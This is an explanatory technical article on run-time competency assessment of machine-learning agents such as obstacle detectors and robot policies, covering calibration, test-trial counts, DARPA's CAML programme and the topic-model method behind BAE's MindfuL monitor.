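# Real-time competency assessment of machine learning agents under changing environmental conditions

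## What a run-time competency assessment is

Run-time competency assessment means estimating, while a machine-learned system is running, how well it will do its task in the current conditions. The system being assessed is called the agent. It can be an obstacle detector, a robot's control policy, or some other component trained on data instead of programmed rule by rule. A separate component, the competency monitor, runs alongside the agent. It identifies the current conditions (light, weather, the state of the sensors and anything else that affects performance), estimates the agent's chance of success in them, and passes the estimate to the agent or to the person in charge.

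A small self-driving vehicle might steer by a single camera, with a neural network that checks each image for obstacles and an operator who requires a 99% success rate. At noon, a monitor matches the bright, dry scene to 1,000 earlier runs and displays an expected success rate above 99%, so the vehicle drives on. At dusk, the contrast drops. The network's answers keep the same format and speed, so the operator can't tell from its output that anything is wrong, but the monitor's estimate falls to 96% and the vehicle slows down. When it starts to rain, the monitor finds only 100 comparable runs, of which 80% succeeded, and recommends that a person take over. The noon and rain figures come from sample statements in BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020); the dusk figure is invented. Slowing down and handing over control are both fallbacks, the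 actions a system takes when the estimate is too low. Other fallbacks are stopping and switching to a different controller.

Conditions can also degrade an agent's performance in combination. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) traced a severe loss of stop-sign detection in a driving simulator to heavy rain combined with another vehicle partly hiding the sign. A monitor that kept separate records for rain and obstructed views could rate each as acceptable and miss their combined effect.

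### Competency as a relation

"How good is this detector?" has no answer until someone fills in the rest of the question. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, supply the missing parts. The agent *A* consists of the algorithms, models and data that do the task. The context *C* holds everything else that bears on performance, including the hardware, so a cracked lens changes the conditions and leaves the agent as it was. The agent's actions in that context produce outcomes *O*, such as a delivery time or a count of collisions. An evaluator, who may be a user, a designer or another piece of software, compares the outcomes with a standard Σ, the level of performance that the operator requires. Where the outcome either meets the standard or does not, competency at a task *T* comes down to a conditional probability:

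$$c = P(O \text{ meets } \Sigma \mid A, T, C)$$

The part of the monitor that estimates *c* from the conditions is the performance predictor.

One example is a self-driving doughnut truck that must reach its customer before a motorcycle gang intercepts it. Changing the cargo to bread or medical supplies barely affects the truck's competency, because the drive is no harder. But if the truck must also save fuel or avoid potholes, and its designers planned for neither, its competency can fall even though its software hasn't changed. A shorter deadline can also lower its competency.

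Israelsen and colleagues ask how an agent gets its results as well as what those results are. For a neural network, one way to describe the "how" is to record its activations, the numbers its internal units output while it processes an image, and to group similar patterns together. Each group is a strategy, a recurring way of doing the task. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, show why an operator might care about strategies. Suppose that in training the agent normally used strategy 1 in darkness and used strategy 8 only in sunshine. If it uses strategy 8 at night, it is probably handling the image in the wrong way, which is a reason for suspicion even before anyone knows whether its answer was right.

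### Confidence scores and unusual inputs

A network that classifies images usually ends in a softmax layer, which converts its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. Engineers often read the largest of these as the network's confidence. This score applies to one answer about one image and does not account for the operator's standard. The same computation produces both the answer and the score, so if rain on the lens makes an embankment look like open road, the network may well output "free" with a high score. Allen (2021) argues in *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems* that such scores reflect only the training data and often do not work as probabilities. A monitor can still use the score as one input among several if it checks the score against how often the agent succeeded in similar conditions.

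Another related technique checks for distribution shift, a difference between the agent's training data and the data it encounters in use. The shift may be gradual or sudden, as when a sensor fails. Out-of-distribution detection computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives the largest softmax value as the baseline score. The technique is useful because, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), deep networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse on anything else.

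That is only a tendency. An object detector may correctly detect a bright pink car although it saw none in training, and it may keep failing in rain even though many of its training images show it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore propose judging monitors by the wrong predictions they catch. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they spotted unusual data did not identify the one that was best at detecting errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) takes the same position and points out that classifiers usually get some of their own training images wrong, so errors also occur on familiar inputs.

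Unfamiliarity still matters because a performance estimate has no basis without comparable experience. In Allen's example, a person and a machine have to search 1,000 images for aeroplanes. The monitor passes 100 images to the person because they are unlike anything the machine trained on. It also passes on 10 that look familiar but have a low expected performance. The machine handles the remaining 890. Engineers would follow up the two rejected groups differently. The 100 unfamiliar images call for new kinds of training data. For the other 10, a better sensor or a different model may help more, because the machine has already trained on similar examples and its expected performance is still low.

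### Before, during and after a task

The dispatcher of the doughnut truck needs an estimate before departure to decide whether the run should go ahead. If the dispatcher learns halfway through that a road is closed, they need another estimate. After the run, an assessment can help the engineers decide whether the software or the hardware needs an upgrade.

Before departure there are no observations of the run, so Israelsen and colleagues simulate it many times with a world model, which predicts the next states of the environment from the current state and the agent's actions. During and after the run, they can compare these predictions with what happened. Assessing at run time is useful because an estimate from the morning can be out of date by the afternoon, but each new estimate takes computing time. In their method, the computing time for the advance assessment grows with the number of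 simulated runs multiplied by the number of steps in each, and a vehicle in traffic cannot always wait that long.

Some run-time assessments cover much less than a whole task. For example, the monitor for a vehicle's obstacle detector may estimate only whether the detector will get the current image right. A separate estimate is needed of whether the vehicle will reach the depot, because that also depends on the planner, the brakes and the road ahead.

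### Calibration, false alarms and missed failures

The monitor is also a model and can be wrong. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish an agent's perceived competency from its actual competency, and liken the gap to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overrate their ability. A monitor that outputs probabilities can be checked for calibration. The agent should succeed in about 80% of the cases to which the monitor gives an 80% chance of success. If the monitor predicts that the gang will catch the truck on one run in ten and the gang catches it on three in ten, the monitor is overconfident. A monitor can be well calibrated even when the agent is poor, for example if it predicts a 5% chance of success and the agent succeeds about 5% of the time.

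A monitor can also be calibrated overall and still be useless. Suppose the vehicle spends four fifths of its time in sun, where it succeeds 99% of the time, and one fifth in rain, where it succeeds 80% of the time. Its overall success rate is about 95%, so a monitor that always displayed 95% would pass a calibration check over the whole year but mislead the operator every time it rained. The estimate has to change with the conditions and be calibrated within each of them.

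Operators usually need a decision as well as a number, so they set a threshold below which the monitor issues a warning. The monitor can make two kinds of mistake: a false alarm, when it warns but the agent would have succeeded, and a missed failure, when it gives no warning and the agent fails. Raising the threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms. The right setting depends on how serious each mistake is, and a collision with an embankment is worse than a needless stop on an empty track. Accurate estimates can also lead to false alarms. If the monitor correctly puts success in rain at 80% and warns on every rainy image, four in five warnings will be false alarms, though an operator who requires 99% success may still want them.

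### Chance and lack of knowledge

An estimated success rate of 80% in rain may come from a thousand runs or from ten. With 800 successes in 1,000 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 77% to 82%. Most of the remaining uncertainty about the next run is due to chance, such as where each raindrop will land on the lens, which the record doesn't include. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more runs of the same kind will not remove it. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 44% to 97%, and the main problem is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, which more runs would reduce.

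In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), Jiangying Zhou, a programme manager at the US military's research agency, described a choice between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The second is 99% accurate but has done the task fewer than 100 times. If we take the runs as 1,000 and 100, the intervals are roughly 88–92% for the first car and 95% to just under 100% for the second. The second car is therefore the better choice despite its shorter record, as long as its runs included rain as heavy as tonight's. The formula can't check that condition, because it measures the uncertainty that comes from a small sample and assumes that the sample resembles the case at hand.

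A monitor can also start with near-complete uncertainty and narrow its estimates as successes and failures come in. *CUBICS* (2026) does this for a perception component, with a separate estimate for each of eight situations defined by rain, wind and time of day. In a synthetic trial, the researchers assigned the failure rates themselves, with the highest for a wet, windy night. They could therefore check the estimates against the true rates, but the trial doesn't show whether eight categories would capture what makes a real camera fail.

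### The DARPA programme and MindfuL

DARPA announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme in January 2019. According to DARPA's *CAML*, machine-learning systems could perform well in familiar contexts but could not report their strategies, how complete their training was or how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. The programme was meant to enable systems to report this information in a form that a human teammate could understand. StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a transcription of the solicitation, says the programme was also needed because learning systems and their surroundings had become so complex that end users could no longer rely on traditional verification to predict competency.

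DARPA split the work into four areas. Contractors had to build a memory of the conditions an agent had experienced, summarise its behaviour as strategies and the factors that controlled them (the solicitation's example is a car that drives slowly on dirt roads), turn both into plain statements of competency, and demonstrate the result on military platforms. SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems won contracts worth $20.9 million in total for three years of research and one year of demonstrations, according to *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, but research on the same problem has continued elsewhere, recently in *CUBICS*.

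BAE Systems, a defence company, developed its entry, MindfuL, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The first release, in 2020, could detect, at a basic level, environments the agent had not been trained for. MindfuL attaches to an agent from outside and places no requirements on how engineers trained it. It compresses each camera image into a short summary of the conditions, compares the summary with past experience, and uses it to predict the agent's strategy and performance. Allen, who led the project, writes that the performance estimate would work even for agents without a deep network, but the strategy estimate needs a network's activations.

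BAE's researchers published work on two different agents, which are easy to confuse because both started from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and both used the Gazebo robot simulator.

Allen's 2021 dissertation describes a classifier built by replacing AlexNet's final layer with one that has two possible answers, "blocked" and "free". A simulated ground robot carried a camera, which took 800-by-800-pixel images, and a LiDAR sensor, which measures distance with laser light. The LiDAR reading determined the correct answer for each image, which was "blocked" if the nearest obstacle was within 6 metres and "free" otherwise. The classifier judged each image separately and did not steer the robot.

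Planer and Sierchio's 2022 paper describes an agent that estimates the distance to an obstacle. Any obstacle within 8 metres requires a manoeuvre. The researchers generated 80,000 images under conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the agent on half of them. They measured its competency on that same half, although a network usually performs better on its training images than on new ones.

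An obstacle 7 metres away therefore counts as "free" in the first set-up and calls for a manoeuvre in the second. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a distance estimate can be wrong without changing what the vehicle does. If the agent places an obstacle at 5 metres when it stands at 3, the vehicle still turns away. If it places one at 8.5 metres when it stands at 7.5, the error is smaller, but the vehicle keeps going when it should turn. Planer and Sierchio use mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between estimated and true distances, as their working measure of performance. By this measure, the harmless mistake is four times worse than the dangerous one. Their example of an operator's requirement, that in sunny conditions the agent must detect 99% of obstacles in time to avoid them, does not have this problem because it refers to the task.

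## Setting the standard and testing the agent across conditions

Before a monitor can predict success, engineers have to define success and record when the agent achieves it. For the small vehicle with the camera, they choose an outcome that matters to the drive, state it as a measurable standard, and list the conditions that could affect it. Then they test the vehicle in those conditions often enough to support a claim about its competency.

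### Choosing the outcome

Engineers usually score an obstacle detector by its average accuracy, which is a poor guide to whether a vehicle will hit something. One common score is recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall by as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They propose to score a missed object by how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid it. For a stationary obstacle at distance *R*, a vehicle with speed *v* and reaction time *t* needs a deceleration of

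$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - vt)}$$

With an assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) must brake at about 1.1 m/s² to stop before an obstacle 50 metres ahead in its lane, which is gentle braking. If the obstacle is 10 metres ahead, the vehicle must brake at 7.1 m/s², not far below its assumed limit of 10 m/s². A separate score for phantom obstacles measures how much speed the vehicle would lose by braking unnecessarily. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds chosen for a critical error. A developer could therefore remove most of a detector's errors without removing any of the critical ones.

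Standard scores also don't reflect whether the detector places an object too close or too far away, though only the second error delays braking. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several scores with the collision rate of a simulated vehicle. Mean average precision, the usual summary of detection accuracy, had a correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate. The correlation was 0.93 for a score that also penalises a detector for placing an object too far away or leaving part of it uncovered.

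A simpler remedy is to keep recall but compute it separately for the objects that matter most, as *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) did for objects that pose an imminent risk of collision. More recent scores also factor in how bad the collision would be. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the urgency of each missed object by the likely severity of hitting it, and gives extra weight to the worst miss so that many easy detections cannot offset it.

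### Writing the standard

Planer and Sierchio's requirement that the agent detect 99% of obstacles in time still needs a numerical definition of "in time". Suppose the operator will accept braking of up to 3 m/s². By the formula above, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s must detect a stationary obstacle at least 20 m away. At 15 m/s the distance rises to 42 m, so a detector that meets the standard at the lower speed may fail it at the higher speed. Each trial is one approach to one obstacle, and the agent succeeds if it reports the obstacle before the vehicle comes within the required distance. The operator also needs to set a limit on needless stops, because without one, a detector that reports obstacles everywhere would pass.

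The required success rate depends on how many times the agent must succeed during a job. A vehicle that meets 100 obstacles a day and detects each with a probability of 99% has only a 37% chance of getting through the day without a miss, if the misses are independent. To get through 99 days in 100 without a miss, it would need to detect each obstacle with a probability of 99.99%.

Israelsen and colleagues note that a standard may come from a user, a company policy, a design specification or a legal body. The resulting claim can be specific, and someone has to test each condition it includes. In their example, a doughnut truck can avoid a gang over 80 kilometres while carrying a 200-kilogram load at no more than 50 km/h, with the roadside sensors at 0 to 30°C.

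### Listing the conditions

Published taxonomies offer a starting list of conditions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) issued one for automated vehicles, ISO 34503. It gives developers a format for describing an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. Its three branches are scenery, including junctions and road surfaces; environmental conditions, including temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity; and dynamic elements, which are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The categories can be quite precise. For example, a diagram in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) gives light rain as 2.5 to 7.6 millimetres an hour.

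ISO distinguishes the design domain from the target operational domain, the real-world conditions in which the vehicle will have to work, and accepts that in practice no design domain covers everything in the target. It therefore recommends tests at the boundary of the design domain and outside it. But the taxonomy doesn't show which of its entries affect a particular agent, so engineers still have to find out whether wind, for example, makes any difference to their camera. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) even argues that the standard is misnamed, because its list describes operating conditions in general.

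ISO 34503 also leaves gaps that matter for competency assessment. It does not cover test procedures or the requirements for monitoring conditions on the road. Conditions inside the vehicle, such as a damaged sensor, appear only in an informative annex, which sets no requirements, even though a damaged sensor is one of the main things a monitor should catch. A rainfall figure also doesn't describe the image the agent works from. At 5 millimetres an hour, a freshly wiped lens and a lens covered in drops produce very different images.

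*The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (2024) addresses this last gap by sorting conditions into seven levels of detail. The scheme came out of efforts to trace unexpected test results to their causes. According to the paper, people cannot label such details by hand across terabytes of sensor recordings.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the engineers want to claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent succeeds more than 99% of the time in one set of conditions. If the true rate were exactly 99%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*, and it would be smaller for any lower rate. They need an *n* that makes this chance 5% or less:

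$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So they need 299 trials without a failure, 473 with one failure, or 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate that a simulated robot needs about 45 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. A perfect record over a small number of trials is much weaker evidence than it seems. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that after 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower end of a 95% interval for the success rate is only 83.2%.

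Suppose the vehicle has to work in five kinds of weather, at four light levels, with obstacles at three distances. That makes 60 combinations, and 299 trials in each come to 17,940. At five minutes a trial, the tests would take 62 days around the clock. Adding one more condition with two values, such as a clean or dirty lens, would double the total.

Even this figure is optimistic, because a good agent will often fail the test. An agent with a true success rate of 99.9%, a tenth of the failures the standard permits, has a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Its chance of doing so in all 60 combinations is about one in 60 million. The engineers would have to permit some failures and run more trials. The 95% confidence also applies to each combination separately. If the agent's true rate were 99% in all 60, about three would pass by luck. Holding the chance of even one passing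 by luck to 5% requires 706 trials without a failure per combination, or 42,360 in total.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous run. For the vehicle, 299 consecutive camera frames of one embankment are closer to one trial than to 299. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) similarly cautions that when a claim is about objects a robot has never seen, the sample size is the number of objects, however many times the robot tries each one.

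### Getting by with fewer trials

The easiest way to reduce the total number of trials is to pool conditions, but pooling can hide the failures the tests should find. Suppose the agent always succeeds in 59 of the 60 combinations and succeeds 80% of the time in the last, heavy rain at night with a near obstacle. If the engineers run five trials in each, 300 in all, there is a 33% chance that they see no failures and can claim an average success rate above 99%. The claim would be true, since the average is 99.7%, but the vehicle would still miss one in five near obstacles in heavy rain at night. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, has the same limitation. With ten trials per task, the uncertainty on one task's success rate is about 30 percentage points either way when the rate is near 50%. *RoboLab* therefore reports totals across tasks and recommends at least 100 trials for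 a claim about any single task. Pooling is safe only where the agent performs about equally well across the pooled conditions, and the engineers don't know where that is before they test.

Rejecting a combination takes far fewer trials than approving it, so it makes sense to choose later tests based on earlier results. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail two or more trials out of ten in fewer than one batch in 200. The engineers can therefore run ten trials in every combination, 600 in all, and set aside any combination with two or more failures as unfit for now. They can then use the remaining trials on the combinations the operator most needs. *CORE-RL* proposes something similar for a single certification, adding trials only while success still looks feasible. Tests aimed at weak spots overstate how often the agent fails in ordinary use, so the engineers have to weight each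 combination's results by how often the vehicle will encounter it.

Stopping early also needs care, because a tester who checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as they look good is more likely to be misled by a lucky run. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calls for a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid however often the tester looks. It also recommends graded scores. In one comparison of robot policies, a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish took only 18 with a continuous score. The vehicle's engineers could record the distance at which the detector first reports each obstacle. If obstacles must be reported at least 20 metres away and the detector keeps first reporting them at 21 or 22, the engineers have found a weakness before the first failure. But inferring a failure rate of one in a hundred from a few such distances would require assumptions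 about rare cases they haven't seen.

### Predicting failures from edited images

Engineers can also alter existing images to estimate how the agent would perform under different conditions. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this for a robot arm that picks up objects from a table. They had trained two control policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and pink table surface. In these normal conditions, each policy succeeded about 65% of the time.

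For each of 12 changes, the researchers used an image generator to edit 100 photographs taken at the start of a task. The changes were red, green and blue light, three new table colours, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. The generator produced four versions of each edit, and a second model picked the most faithful or discarded them all. The researchers passed the edited images through the policy, recorded its internal representation of each image, and measured the distance from that representation to the nearest representations of normal images. They counted an image as an anomaly if this distance exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that the share of normal images counted as anomalies matched the policy's failure rate under normal conditions, about 35%. For each change, they predicted that the policy's success rate would equal the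 share of edited images that were not anomalies, so if 80% were anomalies, the predicted success rate was 20%.

More than 500 trials on the real robot tested the predictions, with at least 20 for each change and policy. The predicted and measured success rates differed by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The predicted ranking of the changes from most to least harmful was also close to the measured one, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. Some results would have been hard to guess. For one policy, moving the table by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference.

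Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19 as roughly within the noise of rates measured over 20 trials, which is generous. With 20 real trials and 100 edited images, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 0.1 even if the method were perfect. The first policy's gap is about that size, but the second's is nearly twice as large. Neither policy's predictions are nearly precise enough to tell 99% from 97%. The method is more useful for deciding where to run real trials or collect training data. The researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions for the first policy. After further training, the policy's success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

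The edits have limits. Changing the colour of the light did not change the shadows, and the two cameras could show an added object in inconsistent positions. The method cannot cover changes that no camera can see, such as a heavier object. The researchers also chose all 12 changes in advance, leaving for future work a version that would use each round of predictions to choose the next changes.

### When conditions change during a task

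All 60 combinations in the vehicle's test plan hold the conditions fixed from start to finish. On a real drive, rain can start halfway, and a vehicle can leave a dark tunnel for bright sun. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how such changes affect 14 robot policies in simulation, using 8,000 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair start identically and repeat the same actions until the arm gets close to an object. One run then continues undisturbed, while the other undergoes a single change, such as a moved target, a shifted camera, different lighting or added sensor noise. Because the two runs are identical until the change, a difference in success comes from the change.

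Every policy did worse after the changes, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Each failed between 20.8% and 56.1% of the tasks it had completed when undisturbed. Moving the target hurt 11 of the 14 policies the most, and lighting changes were usually milder. The exceptions were severe, with one policy falling from 43.4% to 0.3% under sensor noise. An average across policies would therefore be a poor guide to which conditions to test for a particular agent.

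For three policies, the researchers also compared a camera shift in the middle of a task with the same shift from the start:

| Policy | Original view | Shifted from the start | Shifted mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

The later shift did less harm, probably because the arm had already made progress in the familiar view. So a test with fixed conditions can make an agent look worse than it would be in use. It can also miss failures. In 84 cases, a policy completed the task with either view held fixed but failed when the view changed partway through. Testing every switch between the vehicle's 60 combinations would add 3,540 cases, so the engineers would have to pick the likely ones, such as the tunnel exit.

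Zhang and colleagues also offer a smaller version with 800 pairs, a tenth of the full set. Overall success rates on it stayed within 2.4 percentage points of those on the full set. They keep the full set for detailed comparisons of individual changes because the smaller version has only about 100 pairs for each change.

### What simulated weather can stand in for

LIBERO-MAX needs 16,000 runs for each policy, which would be impractical on real robots. For the vehicle, a simulator could supply all 17,940 trials without waiting for fog or risking a collision. It can also repeat the same approach to the same embankment with only the rain changed, which is impossible in real weather. This makes it useful for finding combinations of conditions that cause problems and for checking situations that depend mainly on geometry, such as a parked van hiding a sign.

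However, a success rate measured in simulated rain may not hold in real rain. Real rain leaves drops on the lens, makes the road reflect headlights and blurs distant objects, and the agent's performance may depend on details that the simulator renders badly or leaves out. Majumdar and colleagues describe the gap between simulated and real camera images as typically very significant, and expect that it may be even larger for unusual conditions. Their comparison with a real robot covered coloured light and table heights, so it does not measure the error for weather.

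The vehicle's engineers can treat a simulated failure as a reason to run a real test, but they need more evidence before relying on a simulated pass. They could drive in real rain in a few of the 60 combinations, reproduce those drives in the simulator and compare the results. If the results agree, the simulator becomes more credible for similar conditions, though a match in light rain at noon is weak evidence about heavy rain at night. A claim of 99% success in real rain still requires 299 trials there without a failure.

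## Learning a representation of the conditions

The test results are in 60 rows, each labelled with conditions such as "heavy rain, night, near obstacle". On the road, the vehicle's monitor has to find the right row from unlabelled sensor data. One of Allen's camera images contains 1.92 million numbers, with three colour values per pixel, and two images almost never match exactly. The monitor therefore needs to compute a much shorter description of each image to compare with past experience. Engineers can choose the entries in this description themselves, such as one for rain and another for darkness, or train a model to find them in the data. A learned description can capture effects that nobody thought to list, such as drops on the lens, but its meaning is harder to check.

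### What a good description does

Ideally, the description would keep everything in the image that bears on success. If *x* is the image and *z*(*x*) its description, then

$$P(\text{success} \mid x) = P(\text{success} \mid z(x))$$

and the rest of the image would not improve the estimate. In practice, a description may merge conditions that it should separate. If drizzle and heavy rain get the same description, the monitor can only give their average success rate for both, like the monitor that displayed 95% in sun and rain alike.

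A description can also separate conditions that don't affect performance, which wastes evidence. Suppose the 299 flawless trials that support a 99% claim are split by four wall colours. Each group then has about 75 trials, which support a claim of only 96%. Longer descriptions make this worse. Even with just two possible values per entry, eight entries give 256 combinations and 20 entries give more than a million.

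The description should also be stable from frame to frame, or the estimate will flicker and the vehicle will brake for no reason. Averaging over the last second would steady the estimate, but the average would react too slowly at the exit of a dark tunnel. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle covers 10 metres in that second, which is half the distance it needs to stop.

Finally, people have to be able to understand the representation. An operator who learns that the competency estimate fell because of darkness can switch on a lamp, but one who is told only that "Topic 16 is high" won't know what to do.

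### From image to visual words

MindfuL's method comes from text analysis. A topic model treats a document as a bag of words, ignoring their order, and finds groups of words that tend to occur together. *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Teh, Jordan and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of an article on university funding, which draws its words from the topics "education" and "finance". An article on university football would draw on "education" and "sports", and the model should identify "education" as a topic the two articles share. Allen and her team treated each camera image as a document and small visual patterns in it as the words.

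They extracted these patterns with ORB, a free and widely used algorithm that finds corners and similar points in an image and encodes the light and dark pixels around each one. Slightly different codes can describe the same kind of corner, so quantisation then groups similar codes into a limited vocabulary. Allen leaves out the details of this step.

A bag of words does not record where features appear in an image. This is a problem for a vehicle, because an embankment straight ahead would produce much the same words as one off to the side. The team therefore divided the image into regions and recorded each feature with its region, so a corner in the centre and an identical corner at the left edge count as different words.

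ORB encodes which of two nearby points is brighter, so the code for a corner may hardly change when the whole scene gets darker. This helps a robot recognise a place at different times of day, but it is a weakness in a monitor, which needs to detect the change. Darkness can still be detected indirectly, because ORB finds fewer corners at night.

### Learning the topics

The engineers don't know in advance how many topics their images need, and a hierarchical Dirichlet process estimates the number from the data. Statisticians usually explain its basic rule with a restaurant that has unlimited tables. Guests arrive one at a time. When guest *i* comes in, *i* − 1 guests are already seated, *n*<sub>t</sub> of them at table *t*. The new guest chooses a seat with these probabilities:

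$$P(\text{table } t) = \frac{n_t}{i-1+\alpha} \qquad P(\text{new table}) = \frac{\alpha}{i-1+\alpha}$$

The number α is the concentration. Suppose it is 1 and there are two tables, with 6 and 3 guests. The tenth guest joins the larger table with probability 6/10 = 0.6 or the smaller one with probability 0.3, and opens a new table with probability 0.1. With a concentration of 5, the chance of a new table would be 0.36. Guests are more likely to join larger tables, and new tables become rarer as more guests arrive. At a concentration of 1, we expect about 3 tables after 10 guests, 7 after 1,000 and 14 after a million.

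For images, Teh and colleagues' "Chinese restaurant franchise" adds a second level. Each image is a restaurant and its visual words are the guests. Every table serves one dish, which stands for a topic, and all the restaurants share a menu. The first guest at a new table picks the dish. The probability of an existing dish is proportional to the number of tables that already serve it in the whole franchise, and the probability of a new dish is proportional to a second concentration parameter, γ. Suppose γ is 1, and 12 tables serve topic A and 7 serve topic B. The guest then picks A with probability 0.6, B with 0.35 and a new topic with 0.05. The tenth guest starts a new table with probability 0.1, so the chance that this guest introduces a new topic is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

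These probabilities do not yet depend on the word itself. To fit the topics to data, the algorithm multiplies each one by the word's probability under that table's topic. Suppose the tenth word has a probability of 1% under the topic at the larger table, 5% under the topic at the smaller one, and 2% at a new table. The products are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.002, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.26, 0.65 and 0.09. The word will probably join the smaller table, because that table's topic fits it better. One of the fitting methods Teh and colleagues present repeatedly takes words from their tables and reseats them this way. It also reassigns dishes to whole tables. The result is a set of topics whose words tend to occur together.

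In its standard form, the model is

$$G_0 \mid \gamma, H \sim \mathrm{DP}(\gamma, H)$$

$$G_j \mid \alpha_0, G_0 \sim \mathrm{DP}(\alpha_0, G_0)$$

$$\theta_{ji} \mid G_j \sim G_j \qquad x_{ji} \mid \theta_{ji} \sim F(\theta_{ji})$$

where "~" means "is a random draw from" and DP stands for Dirichlet process. From the bottom up, *x*<sub>ji</sub> is word *i* in image *j*, θ<sub>ji</sub> is the topic it comes from, and *F* gives the probability of each word under that topic. *G*<sub>j</sub> is the mix of topics in image *j*. *G*<sub>0</sub> is the mix across all images, and *H* is the distribution from which new topics come. Allen's dissertation writes the second line with one process per topic, but the standard form has one per group of data, which here means one per image.

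The top level makes the images share their topics. *G*<sub>0</sub> is itself a draw from a Dirichlet process, so it consists of separate topics with a weight on each, and every image reuses those topics in its own proportions. If *G*<sub>0</sub> were a continuous distribution such as a bell curve, two images would draw different topics with probability one, and there would be no basis for comparing them.

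The concentration α<sub>0</sub> controls how much the proportions vary between images. For a topic with an overall weight of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.35 when α<sub>0</sub> is 1 and 0.05 when it is 99. Allen's team ran a study on MIT's computing cluster to choose both concentrations, though the dissertation doesn't give the results.

Related methods are still used on unlabelled data. *Prognostics of Multisensor Systems with Unknown and Unlabeled Failure Modes* (2026) uses a single-level Dirichlet process mixture to discover a machine's failure modes. There are no labels because operators often replace a failed system without finding out what went wrong. The discovered failure modes then help a neural network predict how much longer a machine will last.

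### Describing new images

After training, Allen's team froze the topics. The monitor no longer adds or changes them, and it describes each new image by its topic proportions. "Topic 7" therefore refers to the same pattern on the road as it did in training. If the model has assigned every word in image *j* to a topic, its estimate for the share of topic *k* is

$$\frac{n_{jk} + \alpha_0 \beta_k}{n_j + \alpha_0}$$

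where *n*<sub>jk</sub> is the number of words from that topic, *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number of words in the image and β<sub>k</sub> is the topic's weight across all images. The formula pulls the estimate towards the overall average, and the pull is stronger when there are few words. Take a topic with an overall weight of 0.1 and set α<sub>0</sub> to 5. If 300 of 500 words at noon come from the topic, its share is 0.60. If 3 of 5 words come from it on a dark night, its share is only 0.35. The proportions alone don't show that one estimate used 500 words and the other five, so it would make sense to give the performance predictor the word count too.

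A drawback of freezing is that the monitor describes even the first fog it encounters as a mixture of old topics, because the proportions always add up to 1. MindfuL tries to detect unfamiliar scenes by comparing new proportions with stored ones, but a foggy scene could have similar visual words to a familiar scene and still affect the agent differently.

Aviation Today (2020) reported BAE's claim that the system shrinks video data by a factor of 40,000 or more and can store a year of experience from a 55-megabyte-per-second feed in less than 2 terabytes. A year of that feed is about 1,700 terabytes, so compressing it 40,000-fold would leave about 43 gigabytes, far less than 2 terabytes. Once trained, the monitor needs only the sensor data that the agent receives.

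Speed is a bigger constraint. In Allen's timings, encoding took 0.2 seconds per update with a set of 1,000 images and 0.7 seconds with 10,000. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second covers 7 metres in those 0.7 seconds.

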